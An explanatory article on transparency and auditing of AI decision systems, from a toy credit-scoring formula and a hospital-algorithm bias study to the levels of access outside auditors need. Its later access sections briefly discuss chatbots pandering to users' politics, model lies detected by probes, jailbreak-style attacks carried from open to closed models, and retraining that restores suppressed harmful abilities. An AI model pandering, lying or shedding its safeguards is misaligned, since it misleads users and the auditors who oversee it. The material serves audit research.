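# Transparency in AI decision systems: inspecting the inputs and testing how outputs change

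## What it means for a decision system to be transparent

An AI decision system turns information about a case into a score, a recommendation or an action. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and public bodies use them to look for fraud. A system is transparent to the extent that people can find out what information it uses, how it turns that information into a result, and what would have produced a different result. There are two main ways to find this out. Outsiders can inspect the system's inputs, or someone can change the inputs and report how the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. The two methods answer different questions, as a very small example can show, so neither is a substitute for the other.

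### From a record to a decision

Consumer credit is an old and well-documented case. In the United States, it starts with the payment histories that credit-reporting agencies gather from lenders, courts and debt collectors. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) says that each of the three national agencies had files on perhaps 225 million people. These files cover only part of a person's life. No law requires lenders to report to the agencies, so two agencies can hold different files on the same borrower. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* recounts that computer memory was scarce when credit bureaus computerized in the 1960s and 70s, so they kept what they could count, such as the number of credit cards, and dropped impressions of how responsible a borrower seemed.

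The developer next chooses the inputs. Credit files can yield hundreds of candidate variables, and the developer keeps only the best predictors of repayment. To find them, the developer takes a sample of past accounts, some repaid and some not, and fits weights that distinguish the two groups. According to the Federal Reserve, the traditional rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,500 bad accounts. These past accounts are the training data, which are separate from the inputs collected for each new applicant.

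The finished model turns an applicant's inputs into a score, and the system approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and refuses the rest. A lender can move the threshold without changing the model. The term "decision system" covers the model, the data it receives and the rule that turns its score into a decision. "Output" can therefore mean either the score or the decision, and it matters which one someone has measured.

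Consider a lender that asks three yes/no questions. Does the applicant have a steady income (I)? Does the applicant have a history with no missed payments (P)? Has the applicant lived in the area for a long time (R)? A yes counts as 1, a no as 0, and the model is

Score = 40I + 30P + 10R + 20IP

The last term is a 20-point bonus for applicants who have both a steady income and a clean payment history. The lender approves everyone who scores 70 or more. To keep the example simple, we assume that half of all applicants answer yes to each question and that the answers are independent, so all eight combinations are equally common. Ana has a steady income and a long residence, but she has missed a payment, so I = 1, P = 0 and R = 1. Her score is 40 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

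### Why a system can be opaque

Ana may be unable to find out why simply because the lender keeps its formula secret. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2015), the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos gives the usual motives for secrecy: companies fear losing a trade secret, and they fear that people will game a system they understand. He thinks the second fear is often exaggerated, because people can't game criteria they can't control, and if credit agencies published their criteria, people would have to behave responsibly with money to game them.

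Even if the lender publishes the formula, Ana may lack the expertise to interpret a term like 20IP, so whether a model counts as interpretable depends partly on who is reading it. PyKale's *System transparency*, a page of course notes that follows work by Ostmann and Dorobantu, uses an even simpler model to show what a competent reader can learn from a formula: score = 200 + 0.5 × weekly income. The reader can see that the model has one input, that each extra pound a week adds half a point, and that a score of 600 requires a weekly income of £800.

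Complexity can make a system opaque even to experts. A model may have so many interacting parts that a specialist can describe its general structure but not explain how a given applicant's inputs produced a given score. PyKale notes that it is generally possible to identify the inputs even in a complex model, but harder to tell how the model transforms them and under what conditions it would return a particular output. Many of the field's most useful methods are among its least transparent, according to *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Logic-based systems at the time were typically easier to follow than statistical ones but less widely used.

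These obstacles call for different remedies. Disclosure overcomes secrecy, and a competent intermediary can make up for a lack of expertise. Neither helps much with complexity, so the practical approach is often to experiment on the system. Experimenters can do this with black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs but not examine the model's internals. White-box access lets them examine those internals, such as the model's weights and intermediate values. How much of either kind of access an auditor needs is disputed. Because a firm can blame complexity when it is actually unwilling to disclose, it is worth checking which obstacle applies in a given case.

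### Transparency and its neighbors

The word "transparency" causes confusion because different communities define it differently. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) collected seven definitions. People who work on data collection use it to mean telling consumers how a firm gathers their data, while people who care about reproducibility use it to mean disclosing enough for others to reproduce a system's performance. A regulator and an engineer can therefore agree that a system must be transparent and mean entirely different things. Mei and colleagues sort the literature by whether it concerns the data, the system or the individual output, which at least shows how the meanings differ.

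*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use, and explainability as making those processes understandable to people. The lender is transparent if it publishes its formula, and it gives Ana an explanation when it tells her that it refused her loan because she missed a payment.

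An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated claim, standard or law, and a system is auditable if its features and records make such a check possible. Among these, Verma and colleagues mention documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and they hold that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. For example, the lender could keep its formula from the public but log every application with its inputs, score and decision, and let an auditor rerun them all. The auditor could then check every decision, even though the public would learn nothing about the formula. If the lender instead published the formula on its website but kept no logs, anyone could read how the score is supposed to work, but they couldn't establish that the lender scored Ana that way.

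Who does the checking also matters. A firm's own audit team can look at source code and training data, but firms rarely share the results, and according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. This explains the interest in third parties, meaning people or organizations that neither built nor operate the system and do not work for those who do.

Accountability means that a person or organization answers for what the system does and puts things right when it goes wrong. In its 2019 guidelines, which Verma and colleagues quote, the European Commission's expert group on AI gave auditability a key role in accountability and asked for accessible redress. Diakopoulos also treats transparency as a means to accountability. Transparency alone does not ensure accountability, because a lender could disclose everything about a bad system and keep using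 it.

### From credit files to algorithms

People wanted this kind of openness before the current terms for it existed. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve. Congress examined the practice as it spread. A Senate committee report of January 1976, preserved in the White House's file on the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), describes systems that gave points for eight to twelve characteristics of an applicant and compared the total with the record of earlier customers. In the report's figures for one large retailer, about 10 percent of balances were two months or more overdue among customers in the lowest score band, against about 2 percent in the highest, so the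 scores were related to repayment. Some senators still thought it unfair to judge an applicant by the statistics of similar people, but the majority considered a carefully built scoring system fairer than the impressions of individual loan officers.

The committee was more concerned that lenders had no duty to explain a refusal and rarely gave even a cursory reason. It wanted lenders to tell applicants, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job or a "short residence in the area". It argued that explanations would let applicants correct mistakes and learn where their credit was weak, and that a lender that might have to explain a decision would be less likely to base it on improper grounds. President Ford signed the bill, which included a right to reasons, that March.

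*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) applies the problem to machine learning through a hypothetical bank. Its mortgage algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet approvals of Black applicants fall. When someone submits ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a sequence of readable tests, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. The address is then a proxy, an input that carries information about another attribute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that algorithms with social functions must be "transparent to inspection", and they also required responsibility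 and auditability. The example is not evidence about real banks, but it shows that an auditor can detect a problem by submitting test applications and still need to inspect the algorithm to find the cause.

By 2015, Diakopoulos was proposing a standard for algorithmic transparency. He had organized a workshop of about 50 people from the news media and universities, which led to five kinds of information to disclose: the people involved and their purposes; the data; the model, including its inputs and their weights; the accuracy of its inferences; and the fact that an algorithm is in use. He considered publishing the full source code overkill in most cases, and pointed out that carmakers publish crash-test results without publishing how they engineered the car.

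The same article also covers testing how outputs change. Diakopoulos suggested a law that would let members of the public submit data for a government agency to run through its algorithm, including two rows that differ only in a sensitive item such as race. He also described a ranking of programming languages built from 12 data sources. Readers could reweight the sources and watch the order change, which he called sensitivity analysis. Strictly, they were changing the model's weights rather than its inputs, but both methods involve changing something and observing the effect on the output.

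### What the system was given, and what difference it made

In remarks kept in the White House file, Representative Leonor Sullivan described a frustration in 1975 that shows the difference between inspecting a system's inputs and testing how its outputs change. Under the law of the time, a lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to say so. Many of those applicants then went to the credit bureau to look at their records and found nothing that could be called adverse. The lender would not say which item had prompted the refusal, so they still did not know why they had been turned down, even after inspecting the data.

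Inspecting what the system was given can reveal a false entry in the file or an input that should not be there, but it does not show how much difference an input made. Sensitivity analysis measures that difference but cannot detect a false entry. If Ana's file records a missed payment that she made on time, changing P from 0 to 1 will show that the entry matters a great deal, but not that it is false.

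There is a further complication, and the lender's formula is small enough to lay it out completely.

| Steady income | No missed payments | Score, short residence | Score, long residence | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| no | yes | 30 | 40 | refuse |
| yes | no | 40 | 50 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 90 | 100 | approve |

Long residence adds 10 points to every applicant's score in the table, but it changes no decisions because the extra points don't move anyone across the cutoff of 70. An analyst who measures changes in the score will therefore report that residence affects every applicant, while one who measures changes in the decision will report no effect. Both findings are correct, but a lender suspected of penalizing newcomers would prefer to publish the second.

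That result also holds only for this threshold. If the lender lowers it to 50, Ana gets her loan, but an applicant who differs from her only in having a short residence scores 40 points and does not. Residence now decides the outcome for the quarter of applicants who have a steady income and a missed payment, although the model has not changed. An inspector who reads the list of inputs would see the same three, I, P and R, before and after the change.

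Which output to measure depends on how the lender uses the score. If the lender uses it only to approve or refuse loans, the output to measure is the decision. But lenders also use credit risk to set interest rates, and then a 10-point difference in the score may cost borrowers money even if it never leads to a refusal.

The choice also affects what applicants hear. At the original threshold of 70, the lender refuses the applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and a short residence. The lender could truthfully give her the Senate committee's sample reason, short residence in the area, because it lowered her score by 10 points. But she could wait for years, reapply with a score of 50, and be refused again.

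## Letting outsiders inspect the inputs

An outsider who wants to know whether the lender treated Ana properly could ask to see five things: her own record, the list of inputs, the training data, the target that the developer trained the model to predict, and the logs of past cases. No single inspector can check them all. For example, a statistician with the training data can tell whether the lender's past borrowers resembled Ana, which she can't, but would have to ask her whether she missed a payment.

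### Ana's record and the list of inputs

To check her record, Ana gets a copy of the file that the lender used, compares it with her bank statements and asks for a correction where they differ. Hardly anyone else could find these errors, because a false missed payment looks like a real one to a person without the statements. She needs the values that the lender used, because a clean copy from one credit agency doesn't rule out an error in the file that another agency sent.

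An accurate record still won't explain Ana's score, as Representative Sullivan's refused applicants had found. She may also need to know how she compares with other people. Explaining a score may therefore require releasing data about others, or at least a summary, according to *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* (2018), an essay from the American think tank New America.

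A regulator, a lawyer or a specialist in the field can check the list of inputs without seeing anyone's personal data. The inspector asks what each field means and why the decision requires it. In a lending system, this can reveal an improper input, such as an applicant's religion, or a length of residence that the lender can't justify using. The inspector needs each field's definition as well as its name. According to New America, in the databases where American communities record services for homeless people, column names often mean nothing to an outsider, a single column often mixes several types of data, and many values are missing.

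### Training data and its documentation

The best person to inspect training data is a statistician or researcher who knows the population the system will judge. To check whether the data is representative, they compare that population with the people in the data and find out how the developer chose the records and handled incomplete ones. Suppose the lender fitted its weights to customers it had already accepted, nearly all of whom had steady incomes. The weights would rest on very little evidence about people without steady incomes, and nobody could tell this from the formula.

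New America warns that developers may also introduce bias when they clean the data by removing records with missing values or joining two datasets. If people with irregular jobs are more likely to leave the income question blank, deleting incomplete records will remove many of those people from the data.

Privacy often prevents an agency from publishing its data. For such cases, New America proposed that agencies publish statistical summaries and explain how they collected and processed the data. They could also release synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce selected statistical features of the real ones.

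*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard set of questions for describing a dataset. The idea came from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what others should use it for. If the dataset is a sample, they name the larger set, state whether the sample represents it, and describe how they checked. They also describe any missing information, give the share of each subpopulation they identify, and state when they collected the data. With these answers, someone who has never seen a lender's data could notice, for instance, that the sample ends before a recession.

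But a datasheet is the creators' own account, and a reader without the data can't catch a false answer. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. It also does not demonstrate construct validity, meaning that a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to represent.

Dataset creators write least about what an inspector most needs to know. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that documentation in public repositories was most complete on how to use a dataset and least complete on how its creators collected and processed it. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing 602 papers about datasets with the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset documentation. The average paper covered 64 percent of the fields. Over 90 percent of the papers described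 the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or described missing data. These figures are approximate, because a language model extracted the information and people checked its work for only 102 of the papers. Some of the missing information may appear on the datasets' web pages.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, now requires researchers who submit datasets to include Croissant files, which describe the data in a machine-readable format. Arda and colleagues want software to draft these files because users of the repository Hugging Face created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating documentation because they wanted creators to think about the questions in a datasheet before collecting any data. Software also can't extract details that nobody recorded, such as when the data was collected.

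General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from far more material than a single datasheet could describe. EU law requires their providers to publish a summary of this material, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. Providers name the main datasets, describe the data they scraped from websites, collected from users or generated with other models, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content.

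Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works, so a novelist can't use the summary to find out whether a provider trained a model on her book. They need to give only limited information about licensed data. For scraped websites, a large provider lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content it took. The mandatory sections exclude documents that a model retrieves while in use, because these are inputs and not training data. The Commission acknowledges that these documents may have a significant influence on the output.

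Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade these summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted the scores by importance, and turned the averages into letter grades for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, and one, for Microsoft's Phi-4, did not carry the official title. By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The French developer Pleias had earned an A+ on both measures, while OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

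The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers that summer said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions, so readers couldn't look up the pages. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domains. Some wrote only that they "may" filter illegal content.

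A good grade means that a provider filled in the form well, not that it disclosed a lot. Bria AI received an A for usefulness in the January assessment, although it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

### The target, the logs and a hospital algorithm

The target is the outcome that the developer trains a model to predict. A lender's target is repayment, which is close to what the lender cares about. In other fields, the developer may not be able to measure what matters and may choose a stand-in. People who know the field and people affected by the decisions are best placed to judge that choice. They need the exact definition of the target to compare it with the system's purpose.

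An auditor can use a system's logs to look for decisions that depart from the operator's stated rule. A researcher who can also find out what later happened to the people in the logs can check whether those with the same score had the same needs. If they didn't, the score may be measuring the wrong thing.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, inspected the inputs of a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it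 asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The researchers linked each score to the patient's medical records and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

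The cause was the target. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for the care that the patient needed. The model predicted cost well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A patient who gets less care costs less, and the model then gives that patient a lower score. If E stands for an average, the findings are:

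E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, White)

E(illnesses | score, Black) > E(illnesses | score, White)

The first line means that patients with the same score cost about the same regardless of race, so the model is fair if the goal is to predict cost. The second means that the Black patients were sicker, so it is unfair if the goal is to find the people who need help most.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation corrected the selection directly, without a new model. When the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target and none with race as an input,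 the differences in the Black share were smaller.

| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3 percent of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

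Training the model to predict patients' chronic conditions instead of their total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model identified sick patients more accurately, though it was worse at identifying those with high costs.

Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent the researchers would have expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

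After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### How an audit can approve the wrong goal

An analyst who could only change the inputs and watch the score would have had trouble finding any of this. The analyst couldn't have changed a patient's race, because the model did not receive it. Adding a diagnosis or raising last year's costs would presumably have raised the score, as one would expect from a model of medical need. A large effect from past costs might have looked suspicious. But the researchers needed medical records to show that patients with equal scores were unequally sick, because patients' later health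 is neither an input nor an output of the model.

The model would have passed a conventional audit of accuracy, since it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that this can happen whenever an audit begins after an institution has fixed the goal. The institution makes a political choice about what to predict, and the developer turns it into a technical target. The auditor then measures the model against that target and publishes a good result. The original choice gains the authority of an audit, although nobody has examined it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", but they don't suggest that auditors intend to hide anything. They want every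 important audit to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives were considered, and why any stand-in represents the real goal. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objective before the system is deployed.

They overstate their example a little by presenting 46.5 percent as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict chronic conditions reached 26.7 percent. The argument doesn't depend on the larger number, but the hospital study suggests a limit to it. Obermeyer and colleagues also began long after the developer had set the goal, yet they found the fault because they compared the scores with the program's purpose, which was to help patients with complex needs. An audit can therefore start late and still catch a wrong goal, as long as the auditor is free to question it.

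Questioning the target may not produce a single right answer. Cost had some justification, because the program was partly meant to save money. Avoidable cost and chronic conditions are both defensible alternatives, but they select different patients.

### Résumés without names

Anyone who read the hospital algorithm's list of inputs could have confirmed that it did not include race, but not that the inputs carried no information about race. Free text is even harder to judge from a list, because a single item such as "résumé" can contain almost anything. Two experiments from 2026 examined what language models could infer from résumés without names.

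Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had a language model write 100 résumés to suit job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. Human volunteers who saw all the added details did about as well.

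Languages revealed the most about ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues removed the hobbies, volunteering and activities, Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity almost perfectly, but its F1 fell to 0.130 once they removed the languages too. Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested what a model could infer from the other details alone. An employer that deletes only the languages may therefore still leave clues to ethnicity.

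Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version included the same line stating that the candidate spoke professional English. One version of each résumé had no cues about the candidate's background, and the other 30 had cues, ranging from explicit to subtle, that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Chen and Xiao then asked nine models that anyone can download to name the candidate's background or answer that they could not determine it.

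On average, the models identified the intended group 75.7 percent of the time. They always succeeded with explicit cues, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6 percent for one model to 69 percent for another. Random guessing among the five groups would give 20 percent. The average depends on the mix of obvious and faint cues that Chen and Xiao chose, so it is not an estimate for real applicants. The results do show that models can still infer a candidate's group when the résumé contains no name and every candidate lists the same language.

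A model that can infer a candidate's background may still treat everyone alike. To demonstrate discrimination, researchers must show that the candidate's group changes the outcome for otherwise comparable people, and the two experiments' results conflict on this point.

Tan and colleagues asked 18 models to compare each version with the original résumé, and separately to score every résumé against the job description. The Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did best and the Malay and Indian versions worst. When the models scored résumés without giving reasons, the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points in how often they reached the top score for a job.

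Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect of ethnic background on shortlisting or scores. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, and any common effect on the score was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. They also showed how an audit can produce a false alarm. When models had to choose between two résumés, with no ties allowed, the results suggested severe discrimination, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in comparisons with Anglo candidates. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first, and the apparent discrimination disappeared when ties were allowed.

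That flaw can't explain the differences that Tan and colleagues found, because they allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders. The studies may disagree partly because their candidates differed. Chen and Xiao's candidates met every mandatory requirement, which left little room for a difference in shortlisting, while Tan and colleagues gave theirs small weaknesses to avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues also varied the candidates' stated languages. In a further test that varied only the stated language, all four models they tried favored the Chinese-associated version most often. Tan and colleagues caution that their results measure how susceptible models are to strong cues in artificial résumés, not how often discrimination occurs in real hiring.

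An employer could try to remove the remaining cues by deleting the section on activities and interests, but it would have to do this for every applicant. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between the same résumé with and without this section, the models picked the fuller version roughly 59 to 65 percent of the time, whatever background the text suggested.

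## How much access an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor of the lender's system could receive anything from a web form that returns "approve" or "refuse" to the formula, the training data and the lender's internal memos. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different groups typically have. A company's own teams have white-box access. Trusted third-party auditors usually see part of the internals, and regulators see part or all of them. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have only black-box access.

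### Four levels of access

Suppose the auditor can only submit applications and read the decisions. By trying all eight possible applications, the auditor can learn that residence makes no difference at the current threshold, but not that it is worth 10 points.

If the lender also returns the scores, the auditor can work out the whole formula from the same eight applications and say who would gain or lose if the lender moved the threshold. For such a small model, looking at the internals would add nothing. But a model with 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible cases, and a language model accepts almost any text. An auditor can test only a sample of these inputs, and inspecting the internals may reveal something the sample misses.

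The auditor could not learn from queries or internals that the lender had fitted its weights only to customers it had already accepted, or that it planned to lower the threshold next month. Finding this out would require access to documents, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call "outside-the-box" access. They include code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results in this category.

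| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Submit inputs and read the decisions or text | That a particular failure occurs; how outcomes differ between groups |
| Scores and probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Also see how close a decision was, or how likely the model considered each word | Effects too small to change the decision |
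| Activations and weights (white-box) | Also examine the model's calculations and retrain it | Failures that are hard to find by trial and error; abilities that the model normally doesn't show |
| Documents, code and training data (outside-the-box) | Read how the developer built, tested and deployed the system | Causes that lie in the data or the target; whether the company followed its own rules |

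White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it calculates for a particular input. Access to documents is separate, because a company can share them while withholding the weights. For the hospital algorithm, the documents would have been more useful. From the weights, an auditor could have learned how much each diagnosis added to a patient's predicted cost, but not that cost was a poor proxy for need.

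### The case against relying on queries

An auditor can show that a chatbot gives harmful answers by getting one, but 10,000 attempts without one are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody may have thought to try the inputs that cause trouble. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions, and that the results depend on which queries the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

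Queries also don't let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone could later obtain the model without the filter.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input value changes, and use them to search systematically for inputs that make the system fail. This works especially well on images. It is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have still found effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Since the researchers didn't have the closed models' weights, this is also slight evidence that auditors can manage without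 white-box access to the system being audited.

An auditor who can retrain a model can also test what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Developers train models not to use harmful abilities, but a small amount of further training can bring those abilities back.

Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Querying the chatbot may or may not turn up cases of this. But if the auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations and it can't tell whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. A classifier that can tell doesn't show that the model panders, because a model can encode a user's politics without that affecting its answers.

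Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Their paper surveys techniques, so it shows what auditors can do with more access but not how much more accurate their audits become.

### The companies' reasons for limits

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Companies have a better argument for limiting access, which is that a leak could do damage. A rival with the model's weights would benefit from the training without paying for it, and a criminal could use the model without its safeguards. Training data and logs can contain personal information. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. People have used them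 to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*.

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The parties have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

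Casper and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely. Alternatively, auditors can develop tests on a mock model, and the company can run those tests on the real one. It can also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

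These safeguards are not all ready to use. If remote auditors can run any analysis they like, they may be able to reconstruct the weights from the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests. The trial has so far covered only small systems that are not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent companies from observing the tests, so that companies can't prepare their models for them. That is hard to reconcile with having employees watch the evaluators.

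### Comparing access with data and compute

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves with more access. They also varied the auditor's data, meaning the number of available queries or examples, and compute, which they represented by the size of the auditor's own analytical tool.

This tool was a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on new ones, repeating this 64 times for every combination of access, data and probe size. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one closest to the output. If two combinations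 of resources perform equally well, an auditor can substitute one resource for another, and a company that won't give access to its model's internals could offer more queries instead.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Gap = |E(prediction | group 1) − E(prediction | group 0)|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes between two groups. If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, for example, the gap is 0.15. A probe estimated the gap, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

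This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. Suppose an auditor simply compares approval rates for 50 applicants from each group of the lender just described. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.10

This figure is two-thirds of the gap the auditor is trying to measure. It falls to 0.01 with 5,000 applicants from each group, without the auditor looking inside the model.

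### Detecting substituted answers and lies

The other two tasks involved telling bad answers from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

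AUROC = P(bad scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a lie with an honest reply, and the lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

In the substitution task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, the lender could refuse people like Ana but tell the auditor "approve", the answer it gives to applicants who have never missed a payment. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, replacing the response to each query with the response to the most similar input that the model had placed in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

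Probes that saw only the bare prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the word "approve" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, access to the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these bring the average to only about 0.69, though that includes auditors with very few queries. Performance improved little after about 100 queries per model.

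In the fairness task, a large number of queries gives a good estimate of the difference in approval rates only if the answers are genuine, and in this experiment the answers alone did not show whether they were. An auditor may therefore need deeper access, or a cryptographic proof that the answers are authentic, even for this simple measurement.

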